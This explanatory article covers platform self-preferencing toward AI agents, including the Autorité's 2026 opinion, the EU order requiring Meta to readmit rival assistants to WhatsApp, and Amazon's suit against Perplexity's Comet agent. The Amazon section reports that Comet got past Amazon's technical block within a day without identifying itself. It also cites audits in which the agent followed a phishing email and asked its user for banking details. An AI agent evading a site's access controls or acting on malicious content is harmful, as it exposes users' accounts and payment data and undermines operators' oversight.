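# Self-preferencing by platforms that host competing AI agents

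## How a platform can favour its own AI agents

Self-preferencing means that a company treats its own product better than comparable rival products on a platform it controls. The term came into use in disputes over search engines and online marketplaces, where the company that ranked the results also had its own products among them. The same conflict of interest now arises with AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions for a user, such as booking a flight or buying shoes. Most agents depend on infrastructure run by another company, and several of those companies also offer their own agents.

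A host platform is a company that runs such infrastructure. Its own agent is the one it offers, and a rival agent is a competing agent from another firm. An assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is an agent that the user talks to directly. Because the definition includes the word "comparable", it excludes a host that puts its own agent first on merit, meaning that the agent does the job better. The parties to real cases often disagree about whether the host ranked on merit.

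### The hosts

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, spent the first half of 2026 studying the business of AI agents and published its findings in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). The full French text, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), describes how agents reach users.

An operating system controls what any program on a device may do. Google's Android runs on the phones of more than seven in ten French smartphone owners and can come with Gemini preinstalled. A rival agent can read the screen, respond to a spoken command or run in the background only through functions that Google controls. Messaging services are also hosts. Meta has put its assistant, Meta AI, inside WhatsApp, which has about three billion users. A marketplace controls its product pages and checkout. Amazon offers its own agent, Alexa for Shopping, in its store, and an outside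 shopping agent can do little for an Amazon customer unless it can read the product pages and place orders.

Dependence on another company's AI model is harder for users to see. A firm that does not train its own model can rent one, often from a competitor, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's. Perplexity, whose assistant searches the web and cites what it finds, runs partly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell assistants. The Autorité judged this the strongest form of dependence on a supplier, because the supplier controls the model's performance and updates and can raise the price. An agent developer can limit the risk by using several models, or one whose weights are public, though the Autorité doubted that public models would always be good enough to compete.

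AI assistants now also host other companies' software. ChatGPT runs small apps from companies such as Spotify and Booking.com, so a user can start a playlist without leaving the conversation, and Google has built its own YouTube Music into Gemini. The same company can therefore be a host on its own platform and a competitor on someone else's. OpenAI is the host when a travel company's app runs inside ChatGPT, while ChatGPT itself competes with Google's assistant on Android phones.

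### The French opinion of July 2026

The Autorité opened its inquiry on its own initiative in January 2026, received about 40 contributions and heard companies including Google and OpenAI. An opinion of this kind describes a sector and the risks to competition in it, without ruling on whether anyone broke the law.

The Autorité found that launching an agent is easier than expanding one. A newcomer can rent a model but then has to find users, while the large technology companies already have users on their operating systems, browsers, office software and messaging services. One respondent told the Autorité that the main obstacle was often access to users rather than the models' ability. Wide distribution also improves the product, since every exchange gives the developer data on what people ask for and whether the answer satisfied them.

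The Autorité's opinion describes forms that self-preferencing could take. A host might refuse to carry a service, set needlessly restrictive terms for it, or admit only services with which it does not compete. It might also favour commercial partners, which distorts competition even where the host has no competing product of its own. The opinion is good evidence of who controls access to users but weak evidence of how they use that control. The Autorité did not measure how often hosts do any of this, and when it published the opinion, no agent open to the French public could complete a purchase by itself.

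Its headline figure is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market in May 2026. The Autorité took this figure from the French news site 01net, which was citing data from the market-research firm Sensor Tower. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* gives the split as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude.

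These are shares of "true audience", which Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) uses to mean unique users across mobile app and web. Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* (2026) adds that the firm removes duplicates within a single brand's audience. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini would count once for each, so the shares measure reach and are a poor guide to how much anyone relies on one assistant. ChatGPT, the Chinese assistant DeepSeek and Gemini led by time spent in apps in the first quarter of 2026, with nearly 90% between them. The true-audience measure also seems to leave out people who use an agent inside another product, such as Meta AI in a WhatsApp chat or Microsoft's Copilot in Word. This is a serious gap for a study of self-preferencing, because a host's advantage is greatest there.

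OpenAI and Anthropic reached the top by share without owning an operating system or a messaging service. The Autorité acknowledged this but held that growth is expensive for companies that, unlike their competitors, can't build agents into products people already use. EMARKETER also links the decline in ChatGPT's share, from above 50% before March 2026, to competitors that own search engines, office software and operating systems. Gemini's rise fits that explanation better than Claude's does. Sensor Tower found that Claude's share of the US audience had more than tripled, and attributed its growth to a strong presence on the web.

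### Ordering, access and information

Suppose a phone's operating system comes with a travel-booking agent from the same company, and the phone's owner has also installed a rival company's agent. The owner asks the phone for a flight to Lisbon in early May for under $200.

A platform can favour its own agent through ordering, because it decides which agent gets a user's request. It can list its own agent above its rivals, or send the request straight to its own agent without showing a list. Ordering has a stronger effect with agents than on a page of search results, because a spoken answer or an automatic booking can come from only one agent.

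A platform can favour its own AI agent by controlling who may use which functions, and on what terms. For example, it can reserve background execution, the ability to run while the user is not looking at the program, for its own agent. Suppose a user wants a flight under $200 and none is on sale that day. The platform's agent can check fares through the night and book when the price drops at three in the morning. A rival's agent may be just as good, but it cannot do this because it stops when the user locks the phone.

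A platform can also favour its own agent by using information that rivals lack. For example, if the operating system's records show that people who ask a rival agent for a trip on two airlines tend to give up and open something else, the host's engineers can add two-airline booking to their own agent next. The rival's engineers learn nothing about where the host's agent fails.

These ways of favouring an agent reinforce one another. A better position brings more users, whose requests help to improve the agent. After a year, the host may be able to say truthfully that its agent is better and deserves to come first. By then, comparing it with a rival agent will no longer show how the gap arose.

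These practices also differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. Anyone can test ordering by making the same request many times and noting which agent responds. Developers can detect differences in access by comparing what their software is allowed to do with what the host's own software does. The host's use of information may leave no trace outside the company. Each practice can also have an innocent explanation. A host may restrict background execution because it drains batteries and gives malicious programs more room to act, and it needs failure records to repair its own system.

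### When favouring one's own agent pays

Foreclosure means weakening or excluding rivals by denying or degrading something they need from the platform. Hosts can argue that they have no reason to harm their own users, because users who get a worse service leave, but whether that is true depends on a few quantities.

Suppose the host earns $2, perhaps as a commission, when a user picks the rival agent, and $8 when the user picks the host's own. Moving 300 users from the rival agent to its own earns the host an extra $6 each, or $1,800 in total. If each user who leaves the platform in annoyance costs the host $30 in future earnings, 60 departures cancel the gain.

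More generally, let *n* be the number of users moved, *g* the extra earnings on each, *d* the number who leave and *L* the loss on each departure. Favouring its own agent pays the host when

*n* × *g* > *d* × *L*, or equivalently *d*/*n* < *g*/*L*.

In the example, *g*/*L* is 6/30, so the host gains overall as long as fewer than one user leaves for every five it moves.

The hosts' answer is sound when the extra earnings are small. If the host could charge the rival a commission that brought in $7 per user, moving 300 users would gain only $300, which ten departures would cancel. A host that earns as much from the rival as from its own agent gains nothing by steering, which is a version of economists' single-monopoly-profit argument. The answer is also sound when people notice the worse service and can leave easily. Someone who dislikes one assistant can open another in a minute, and the Autorité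 found that many people already use several. Leaving a phone's operating system is harder, because it means buying a new phone, moving apps and photos across, and changing habits.

The effect on the host also depends on whom users blame. Users who see a rival agent pushed down a list may resent the host, but if the rival's fare alerts stop every night, they are more likely to conclude that the rival makes bad software and delete it. The host then gains a user for its own agent without losing any. Worsening a rival's access can therefore harm the host less than biased ordering, even when it harms the rival more. The same trade-off appears in formal economic models of degraded service.

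The example also leaves out later gains. Users who switch to the host's agent bring data with them. A rival agent that handled all of a person's bookings and purchases might one day make the operating system or store underneath it interchangeable, and a host might accept a loss for some time to prevent that. Sensor Tower found that shoppers who used Rufus, the Amazon assistant that became part of Alexa for Shopping, bought at nearly twice the rate of those who did not, which suggests what a platform's own agent may be worth. Some of the difference is probably selection, since people who consult a shopping assistant may already be readier to buy.

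### The case for integration

A host can have good reasons, unrelated to foreclosing rivals, for building its own agent into its platform. The most obvious is engineering, since a team that controls both the agent and the operating system can change the two together, share memory and battery between them, and keep sensitive data on the device. Once outside firms rely on an interface, the host has to document it, secure it and keep it stable, which is hard to do well while nobody knows what agents will need. An agent that can read messages and spend money is also an attractive target for attackers, and giving more companies that power creates more chances for a mistake.

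Integration also leaves one company responsible for failures. When an agent books the same flight twice, the fault may lie in the model, the agent's instructions, the operating system or the airline's website. A traveller who has dealt with a single company knows where to ask for a refund, but when four companies are involved, each can blame another.

Integration can also lower prices. When a host with market power sells access to a separate agent developer that also has market power, each adds its own margin, and the customer pays both. Suppose an agent attracts 12 − *P* thousand subscribers at a monthly price of *P* dollars, and there are no costs. An integrated company maximises its profit by charging $6, which brings in 6,000 subscribers and $36,000 a month. If a separate host charges the developer a fee per subscriber, its most profitable fee is $6. The developer then maximises its own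 profit by charging $9, and only 3,000 people subscribe. The host earns $18,000 and the developer $9,000, so together they earn less than the integrated company, while customers pay 50% more.

The argument that integration removes a double margin applies best to model APIs, where developers pay by usage. It does not apply where access is free. A flat fee, or strong competition among agents, would also remove much of the double margin without integration. Only the host's own agent gets the saving, and rivals still pay the fee.

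The incentive to build platforms may be the most important consideration. A company spends billions on an operating system or a model partly because it expects to sell its own products on top. If it had to offer competitors every new function as soon as it was finished, it would have less reason to develop new functions, and competitors would have less reason to build their own platforms. Integration can also help a challenger enter a market that another company leads. ChatGPT has a 46.4% share and Gemini 27.7%, so a rule that kept Gemini out of Android would protect the largest assistant from its closest competitor. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that applies economic analysis to regulation, has questioned the assumption that AI markets will develop like earlier digital platforms, and cites the rapid release of new models as a sign of intense rivalry.

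The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, accepted in the press release for its opinion *AI agents* that building agents into existing services may benefit users. Most of these benefits come from the host having its own agent, so they do not by themselves justify denying a rival a function that the host could safely share, or withdrawing one that it has shared for years. The argument from incentives is the exception, because a duty to share a function lowers the return on building it. The size of this effect is an empirical question, and it is likely to differ between a mature phone system and a model that its developer will replace within months.

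### The law in outline

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, though holding one is lawful. An authority has to define a market, establish that the company dominates it, show that the conduct can harm competition, and consider any objective justification the company offers. In *Bronner* (1998), a case about a newspaper delivery network, the Court of Justice made refusals of access hard to challenge by requiring the rival to show that it could not do without what it had been refused. In its *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025, the court lifted that requirement for platforms that their owners had developed for other firms to use, a description that fits most hosts of AI agents.

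Such cases take years, so an authority can impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that bind the company during the investigation. It can do this if early evidence points to an infringement and delay would risk serious and irreparable damage to competition.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead sets rules in advance. The European Commission designates the largest platforms as gatekeepers, mainly by size, and fixed duties then apply to the services it names. The Commission does not have to prove dominance or harm in each case. Among other duties, gatekeepers must not favour their own products in ranking and must give outside firms access to certain operating-system functions. By July 2026 the Commission had not designated any AI service, although the DMA's list of eligible services includes virtual assistants. In April 2026, Commission staff wrote that several of the duties already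 applied to some AI technologies. ICLE regards this kind of regulation as rigid and prefers competition law, which it describes as slow but able to adapt to changing markets. The Autorité recommended fully enforcing the existing rules before writing new ones, and asked the Commission to consider bringing marketplaces for AI models under the DMA.

American law gives a rival agent weaker grounds for a claim. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolization, but courts generally let even a monopolist choose whom it deals with. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth and turned away sales to do so. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that decision was near the outer limit of liability. Lower courts have since looked for evidence that the monopolist ended a profitable arrangement and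 accepted a short-term loss that made sense only as a way to hurt a rival.

A host that gives up $2 to earn $8 does not sacrifice profit overall. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), Microsoft had let outside developers use certain functions of Windows 95 before its release, then withdrew access, which favoured its own office programs. A federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft because Novell had not shown that the company as a whole gave up any short-term profit.

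## WhatsApp's exclusion of rival AI assistants

In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for companies using WhatsApp, and by mid-January its own Meta AI was the only general-purpose AI assistant left on the service. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants free of charge. Meta had by then replaced its ban on them with a fee, so the case also raises the question of when charging for access amounts to refusing it.

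### How assistants reached people on WhatsApp

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API. An airline, for example, can use it to tell passengers about a delay and answer their questions. AI companies used the same API to deliver a whole assistant. A user could save the assistant's phone number as a contact and message it without installing anything. WhatsApp passed the message to the AI company's servers, and the model's answer came back as an ordinary chat message.

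OpenAI opened a WhatsApp number for ChatGPT in December 2024, and more than 50 million people had used it by the time it closed, according to *ChatGPT Bids Farewell To WhatsApp* (Kanchwala, 2026). Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, the Spanish assistant Luzia, and Poke, made by the American start-up Interaction, were also available through WhatsApp numbers.

The new terms of 15 October 2025 barred AI assistants from the API if AI was the main service offered, but allowed AI as an incidental part of another service. According to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026), the ban applied to new providers at once and to existing ones from 15 January 2026. A shop could keep a chatbot that answered questions about deliveries, even one running on an OpenAI model, but OpenAI had to withdraw ChatGPT. Meta AI stayed because Meta builds it into the app. The banned products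 were roughly those that competed with Meta AI.

Meta had little to lose by favouring Meta AI in this way. Few people would leave WhatsApp over the removal of ChatGPT, since their friends and family still use the app. Fear of losing users was therefore unlikely to hold Meta back. Meta had also given rival assistants free access, so it lost no fees by removing them, though none of this proves that it meant to foreclose rivals.

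### From a ban to a fee

WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free* (2026) reports that Interaction, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish competitor were the first to complain. The Commission opened an investigation under Article 102 on 4 December 2025. That day its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, told reporters she was considering interim measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Risks Temporary Ban on WhatsApp AI Plan Amid EU Probe* (2025).

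On 9 February 2026 the Commission sent Meta a statement of objections, which sets out the case a company has to answer. Meta replied on 2 March and two days later published a revised policy that lifted the ban but charged AI assistants for access. On 15 April the Commission sent a supplementary statement of objections, taking the provisional view that the fee shut rivals out just as the ban had. European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta's antitrust breach* quotes Ribera's objection to "replacing the legal ban with pricing that has a similar effect". Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta also offered a month of free access in May.

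On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to readmit general-purpose assistants within five working days on the terms in force before 15 October 2025, when access was free. Those terms must stay in place until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

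### When a fee works as a ban

In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors", but neither her remarks nor the Commission's press release gives the amount. Arithmetic can still show how a price that suits most businesses could exclude an AI assistant.

At an illustrative price of 5 cents per message, an airline that sends four messages about a delayed flight spends 20 cents on a passenger who paid €200. An AI assistant's replies are its whole product, and a user who receives ten a day, or 300 a month, would cost the developer €15 a month. If one user in twenty pays €20 a month and the rest pay nothing, the developer earns an average of €1 per user. It would therefore lose €14 per user each month, on average, before paying for any computing.

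Let *r* be the developer's average monthly revenue per user, *m* the number of replies each user receives in a month, and *c* the computing cost of a reply. The developer can bear a fee *f* per reply only if

*f* ≤ *r*/*m* − *c*.

If *r* is €1, *m* is 300 and *c* is 0.1 cents, the highest bearable fee is about 0.23 cents, less than a twentieth of the price in the example. For a light user who receives two replies a day, it is about 1.6 cents. The fee is also hardest to bear for the assistants people like best, because people use them more, which raises *m*. A developer could try to pass the cost on to its users, but Meta AI is free in the same app.

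Charging Meta AI the same fee would not put rivals on equal terms, because Meta's assistant would be paying Meta's messaging service and the group as a whole would be no worse off. The group's real expense is the cost of carrying the messages, which may be far below the fee. An equal fee can therefore exclude every assistant except the host's own. A fee based on the cost of carrying the messages would have much less of this effect, or none.

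OpenAI's behaviour fits the Commission's view of the fee. ChatGPT stayed off WhatsApp in Europe while access cost money, and returned about a month after the order made it free. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because from February onwards OpenAI could see that the Commission might order free access, so it had reason to wait even if it could afford the fee.

### The Commission's reasoning

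For an interim order, the European Commission has to make a provisional finding of an infringement "at first sight", a lower standard of proof than a final decision requires. Its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) sets out three provisional findings, on dominance, abuse and urgency.

The Commission found that since at least January 2023, Meta has dominated the market for consumer communication apps in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The law firm Steptoe (2026) attributes this finding to WhatsApp's large user base and network effects. People use the messaging service their contacts use, so a better service cannot easily win them over one at a time.

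Legally, the abuse is a refusal of access. The Commission held that Meta had closed infrastructure it had developed for other companies and already opened to them. The strict *Bronner* test may therefore not apply. Steptoe explains that the threshold is lower when a dominant company withdraws access it has already granted, particularly to something it chose to open. Ribera described the motive in terms closer to self-preferencing, saying that Meta seemed to expect to use WhatsApp's reach to benefit its own assistant and foreclose rivals.

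Steptoe nevertheless expects the final decision to depend on whether the API is indispensable to assistants or merely useful. Indispensability would be hard for the Commission to prove, since most assistants have other ways to reach people, but *Android Auto* suggests that the Commission may not have to prove it. Meta's best reply is probably that it built the API for businesses to serve their customers and never opened it as a channel for distributing AI assistants. But the terms before October 2025 did not restrict such assistants, and Meta had let ChatGPT run there for most of a year before changing them.

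The Commission was concerned about timing. Small companies can still challenge large ones in the market for AI assistants, but an assistant that loses a route to users also loses the data those users would have supplied. A fine imposed several years after the exclusion would not bring back a start-up that had already closed. Ribera warned that the market could tip, giving one company a self-reinforcing lead, before an ordinary investigation was over.

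### Meta's defences

The Commission published the full text of its decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists three arguments that the Commission rejected: that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. Meta had also complained publicly that the order gave away a paid product to some of the world's largest companies.

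Meta's technical argument has some force, but the Commission's is stronger. A person may exchange a few messages a year with an airline and dozens a day with an assistant, some with images or voice recordings, and Meta did not design its customer-service channel for that traffic. But load depends on how many messages a company sends, and Meta excluded companies based on what their product was for. An assistant with a few thousand users had to leave even if it sent fewer messages than a busy retailer's chatbot, which could stay. Limits on volume would have addressed the problem more directly. Meta's own conduct also makes it hard to believe that the system could not cope. Meta offered to carry the same traffic for a fee in March and for free during a month in May, and The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) notes that Meta launched an AI agent for WhatsApp's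 business users days before the order. A fee can be a sensible way to ration scarce capacity, but it should then be related to what the capacity costs.

Meta's argument that assistants have other ways to reach users is stronger, at least for ChatGPT, the largest of them. OpenAI told its WhatsApp users to move to ChatGPT's own apps and website, and offered to link their accounts so that they could keep their conversations. In May 2026, four months after leaving WhatsApp, ChatGPT still had the largest audience of any assistant. OpenAI has since brought it to other messaging services, including Viber and Kakao. These alternatives are much less useful to a small company. Luzia began on WhatsApp, and Poke's appeal is that people can write to it as they would to a friend. Persuading a stranger to install an app is harder than persuading them to add a contact, and the Autorité de la concurrence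 heard in its inquiry that access to users is often a newcomer's main obstacle. WhatsApp may be close to indispensable for some of the companies that complained, though it plainly is not for ChatGPT.

Meta publicly complained that the order let OpenAI and other giants use a paid product for free, and called it "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Whether the complaint is fair depends on how WhatsApp charges. Businesses pay mainly for messages they start, such as promotions. Replies to someone who has written first, which WhatsApp calls service messages, were free before the change, and MLex reports that the Commission ordered Meta to restore them free of charge. An assistant that only answers questions sends almost nothing but service messages. It was therefore using a concession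 open to other businesses, but far more heavily than they did and without buying the promotions that help pay for the network.

Meta has a reasonable case for charging assistants a fee, but it has not justified one that keeps them out. Ribera objected to the level of the fee, so it is unclear whether a lower one would survive the final decision. For now, the Commission has set the price at zero because that was the price before the dispute, and returning to it avoided an argument about costs. Ribera stressed that the order only required Meta to do what it had been doing voluntarily.

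A stronger version of Meta's complaint about OpenAI is that ChatGPT leads the market, so keeping it off WhatsApp might increase competition by helping Meta AI, one of the challengers, catch up. But the ban also removed Luzia and Poke, and Meta would have gained users without having to offer them a better assistant. The Commission could perhaps have given free access only to small companies, but that would have left less choice for WhatsApp users, many of whom had wanted ChatGPT. In response to a related charge that Europe was protecting its own firms, Ribera pointed out that half of the complainants were American.

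### Interim measures as a tool

In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice recognised the Commission's power to issue temporary orders. Regulation 1/2003, which has governed EU antitrust procedure since 2004, put the power into legislation, and the Commission has used it twice, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 and now against Meta. Some news reports got the timing wrong, including Irish Sun's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access*, which called the Meta order the first of its kind in 17 years. The error probably began with the Commission, whose press release dates the Broadcom order to 2009. Ribera gave the correct year in her remarks, and the law firm Hausfeld confirms it in *Reaching tipping point* (2026).

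In that case the Commission told Broadcom to stop enforcing exclusivity clauses in its contracts with six major customers. Broadcom settled about a year after the proceedings opened and promised to suspend such clauses for seven years. The Commission also established that it could act against harm that builds up gradually, the kind it fears in the market for AI assistants.

In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a company that sold data on medicine sales. The EU court suspended the order within months because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew the measures. Steptoe expects Meta to challenge the finding of urgency on similar grounds.

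That finding is probably the weakest part of the Commission's case. If the market were about to tip, the leader should be pulling away, but ChatGPT's share of the audience fell during 2026 while Claude's grew without the help of an operating system or a messaging service. Many people also use several assistants, which makes tipping less likely. Even so, the Commission only has to show a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition, not that the market will tip. Wrongly imposing the order would also do less harm than wrongly holding back. Meta would lose up to three years of fees from assistants, most of which might never have paid them, whereas without the order some of the small rivals might have been gone by the time the Commission decided.

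Interim measures are meant to work quickly. The Commission issued its order six months after opening the case, which is fast for EU antitrust, but for almost five of those months every rival assistant had faced either the ban or the fee that replaced it. Before the order, Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* observed that the Commission was lagging behind several national authorities in using such powers.

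The Commission used antitrust law rather than the Digital Markets Act (DMA), although WhatsApp falls under the DMA. According to Steptoe, none of the duties listed in the DMA fits the case. The duty on messaging requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services, not to admit AI assistants to its business API. Hausfeld suggests that urgency may explain the choice, but this is less convincing because the DMA also allows interim measures. The Commission can use them only against a likely breach of a listed duty. A month later the Commission used the DMA to open functions of Google's Android to rival assistants, because the Act contains a duty on access to operating systems.

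### Italy and Brazil

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, acted ahead of the European Commission throughout. It opened a case in July 2025, before the ban existed, because Meta had placed Meta AI in various places in WhatsApp. *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, a post by escadas on a Wolters Kluwer law blog, describes how the authority widened the case on 25 November, after Meta changed its terms. It ordered interim measures in December, while existing assistants were still on the service. The Commission at first left Italy out of its own investigation, then included it in the supplementary objections of April 2026.

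In January 2026, Brazil's authority, CADE, suspended Meta's policy there and set fines of 250,000 reais for each day Meta failed to comply. According to PPC Land, CADE found early evidence that WhatsApp dominates instant messaging in Brazil, where 99% of smartphone owners have it installed. The case involved Luzia and Zapia, an assistant from the Colombian company Brainlogic AI. Three authorities working under different laws thus reached the same provisional view of the ban within about seven months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because they were judging the same conduct and could read one another's decisions.

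### The appeal and the return of ChatGPT

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May (2026), the law firm advising Meta. An appeal does not by itself suspend an order of this kind, so a company that wants a suspension has to ask the court for one separately, as IMS Health did.

The deadline for compliance passed in mid-June without public confirmation that Meta had reopened the API. The clearest sign that it had came on 13 July, when OpenAI restored ChatGPT to WhatsApp after almost six months. The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* (2026) describes a service that handles text, images and voice messages and does not require an account. It works only in the EEA, and L'Informaticien's *ChatGPT de nouveau disponible sur WhatsApp dans l'UE* adds that availability depends on the country code of the user's phone number, so people with British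 numbers, for example, could not use it that summer.

The Commission's order restores rivals' access to WhatsApp but does not require Meta to change the placement of Meta AI, which was the original subject of the Italian case. Meta AI is already in the app when users open it, while ChatGPT is once again a contact that they have to know about and add themselves.

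## Amazon's attempt to bar Perplexity's shopping agent

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. Comet opens Amazon's website the way any browser does, so Amazon could not exclude it by changing the terms of an API, as Meta could with rival assistants on WhatsApp. Amazon instead sued under laws written to combat computer hacking. It won an injunction in March 2026 but lost it on appeal in August.

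### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer, much like Google Chrome, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy printer paper, the browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which result to click. This cycle repeats until the order is complete. In the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) found that with this design, Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity said that passwords stay on the user's computer.

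Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to give the Assistant a distinct string, so Amazon could not easily tell it from a person shopping in Chrome. A distinct string would have let Amazon block the Assistant.

When Amazon sued, its own assistant, Rufus, already recommended products and managed shopping carts. Users had to click an icon to open Rufus. Amazon was also testing Buy for Me, an agent that buys from other retailers inside Amazon's app. Rufus's replacement, Alexa for Shopping, answers in the store's search bar by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Amazon counted more than 400 million users of the assistant over the year to October 2026, a figure that presumably includes Rufus users, since the new name dates only from May.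 Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects it to be the "primary shopping agent customers use to shop Amazon".

### From a warning to an injunction

The dispute began in November 2024, before Comet's release, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which could make returns difficult. According to a letter from Amazon's lawyer, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet operating in customers' accounts. Amazon added a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity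 over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the user-agent string to avoid the block.

Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, and a victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can sue. Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's social media contacts on one page, and it had promotional messages sent through Facebook with its users' consent. It continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held it liable. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) concludes from the case that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even when users have willingly shared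 their passwords.

Perplexity seemed to be in the same position, since its customers had given permission and Amazon had refused it. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, who had earlier called the case close, ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet's agent on Amazon. Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order seems never to have taken effect, because Chesney paused it for a week and the appeals court then suspended it during the appeal.

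### Who accesses the site

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Chesney had focused on whether Amazon had authorized the access, but the appeals court first asked who was doing the accessing. The court in *Power Ventures* had not decided that question, because it discussed only permission and assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity's servers did not directly enter Amazon's system, since Amazon sent its pages to the customer's browser. The Assistant could not have violated the CFAA either, because the law punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or company, and the court in Amazon's case classed the Assistant as a tool.

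The remaining question was whether Perplexity itself accessed Amazon through the Assistant. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant's steps, so its actions are Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at checkout without Apple accessing the store. The court held that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not access it merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

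The court supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and on Amazon's reading, a shopper who used Comet might have been an accomplice to a federal crime. Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason. The California law may define access more broadly, but liability under it also depends on which person gained access.

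The court's reasoning is weakest in the step from "the user gives the task" to "the user accesses the site". Unlike Safari, which does not choose what to buy, Perplexity's system makes nearly every decision between a user's request for "a decent toaster" and the order. The court partly acknowledged this by leaving open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to itself be accessing the site. The holding also depends on where the browser runs. An agent that opened Amazon's pages on its developer's servers would contact Amazon directly, so developers now have a legal reason to keep the browser on the customer's machine.

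The court also found little evidence of harm. Amazon's witnesses said the Assistant "may not" choose the best price or delivery method, but the court doubted that shoppers would blame Amazon much for a tool they had picked themselves. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. In August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

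### Amazon's reasons and Perplexity's

Amazon's best argument is that agents should identify themselves. If an agent passes for a person, the store can't watch it for fraud, limit what it does or complain to its developer. Amazon also had good reason to worry about security when it wrote its letter. Kaba cited audits from 2025 in which Comet read an obvious phishing email, visited the malicious site and asked its user for banking details. An agent with that weakness puts customers at risk when it uses an account with a stored credit card, and it would probably cost Amazon money too.

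The argument about bad orders is weaker. Kaba's most specific example is that Comet did not offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. That is a lost convenience, but hardly a reason to ban an agent. The broader claim behind it is that Amazon spent billions of dollars designing how people find products and should not have to let another company replace that design. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

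Perplexity argues that its agent stands in for the customer, like a friend sent to a shop with a list, and that the shop has no right to check who employs the friend. On this view, Amazon wants to require agents to identify themselves so that it can block them. Perplexity also argued that easier shopping means more sales, and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads".

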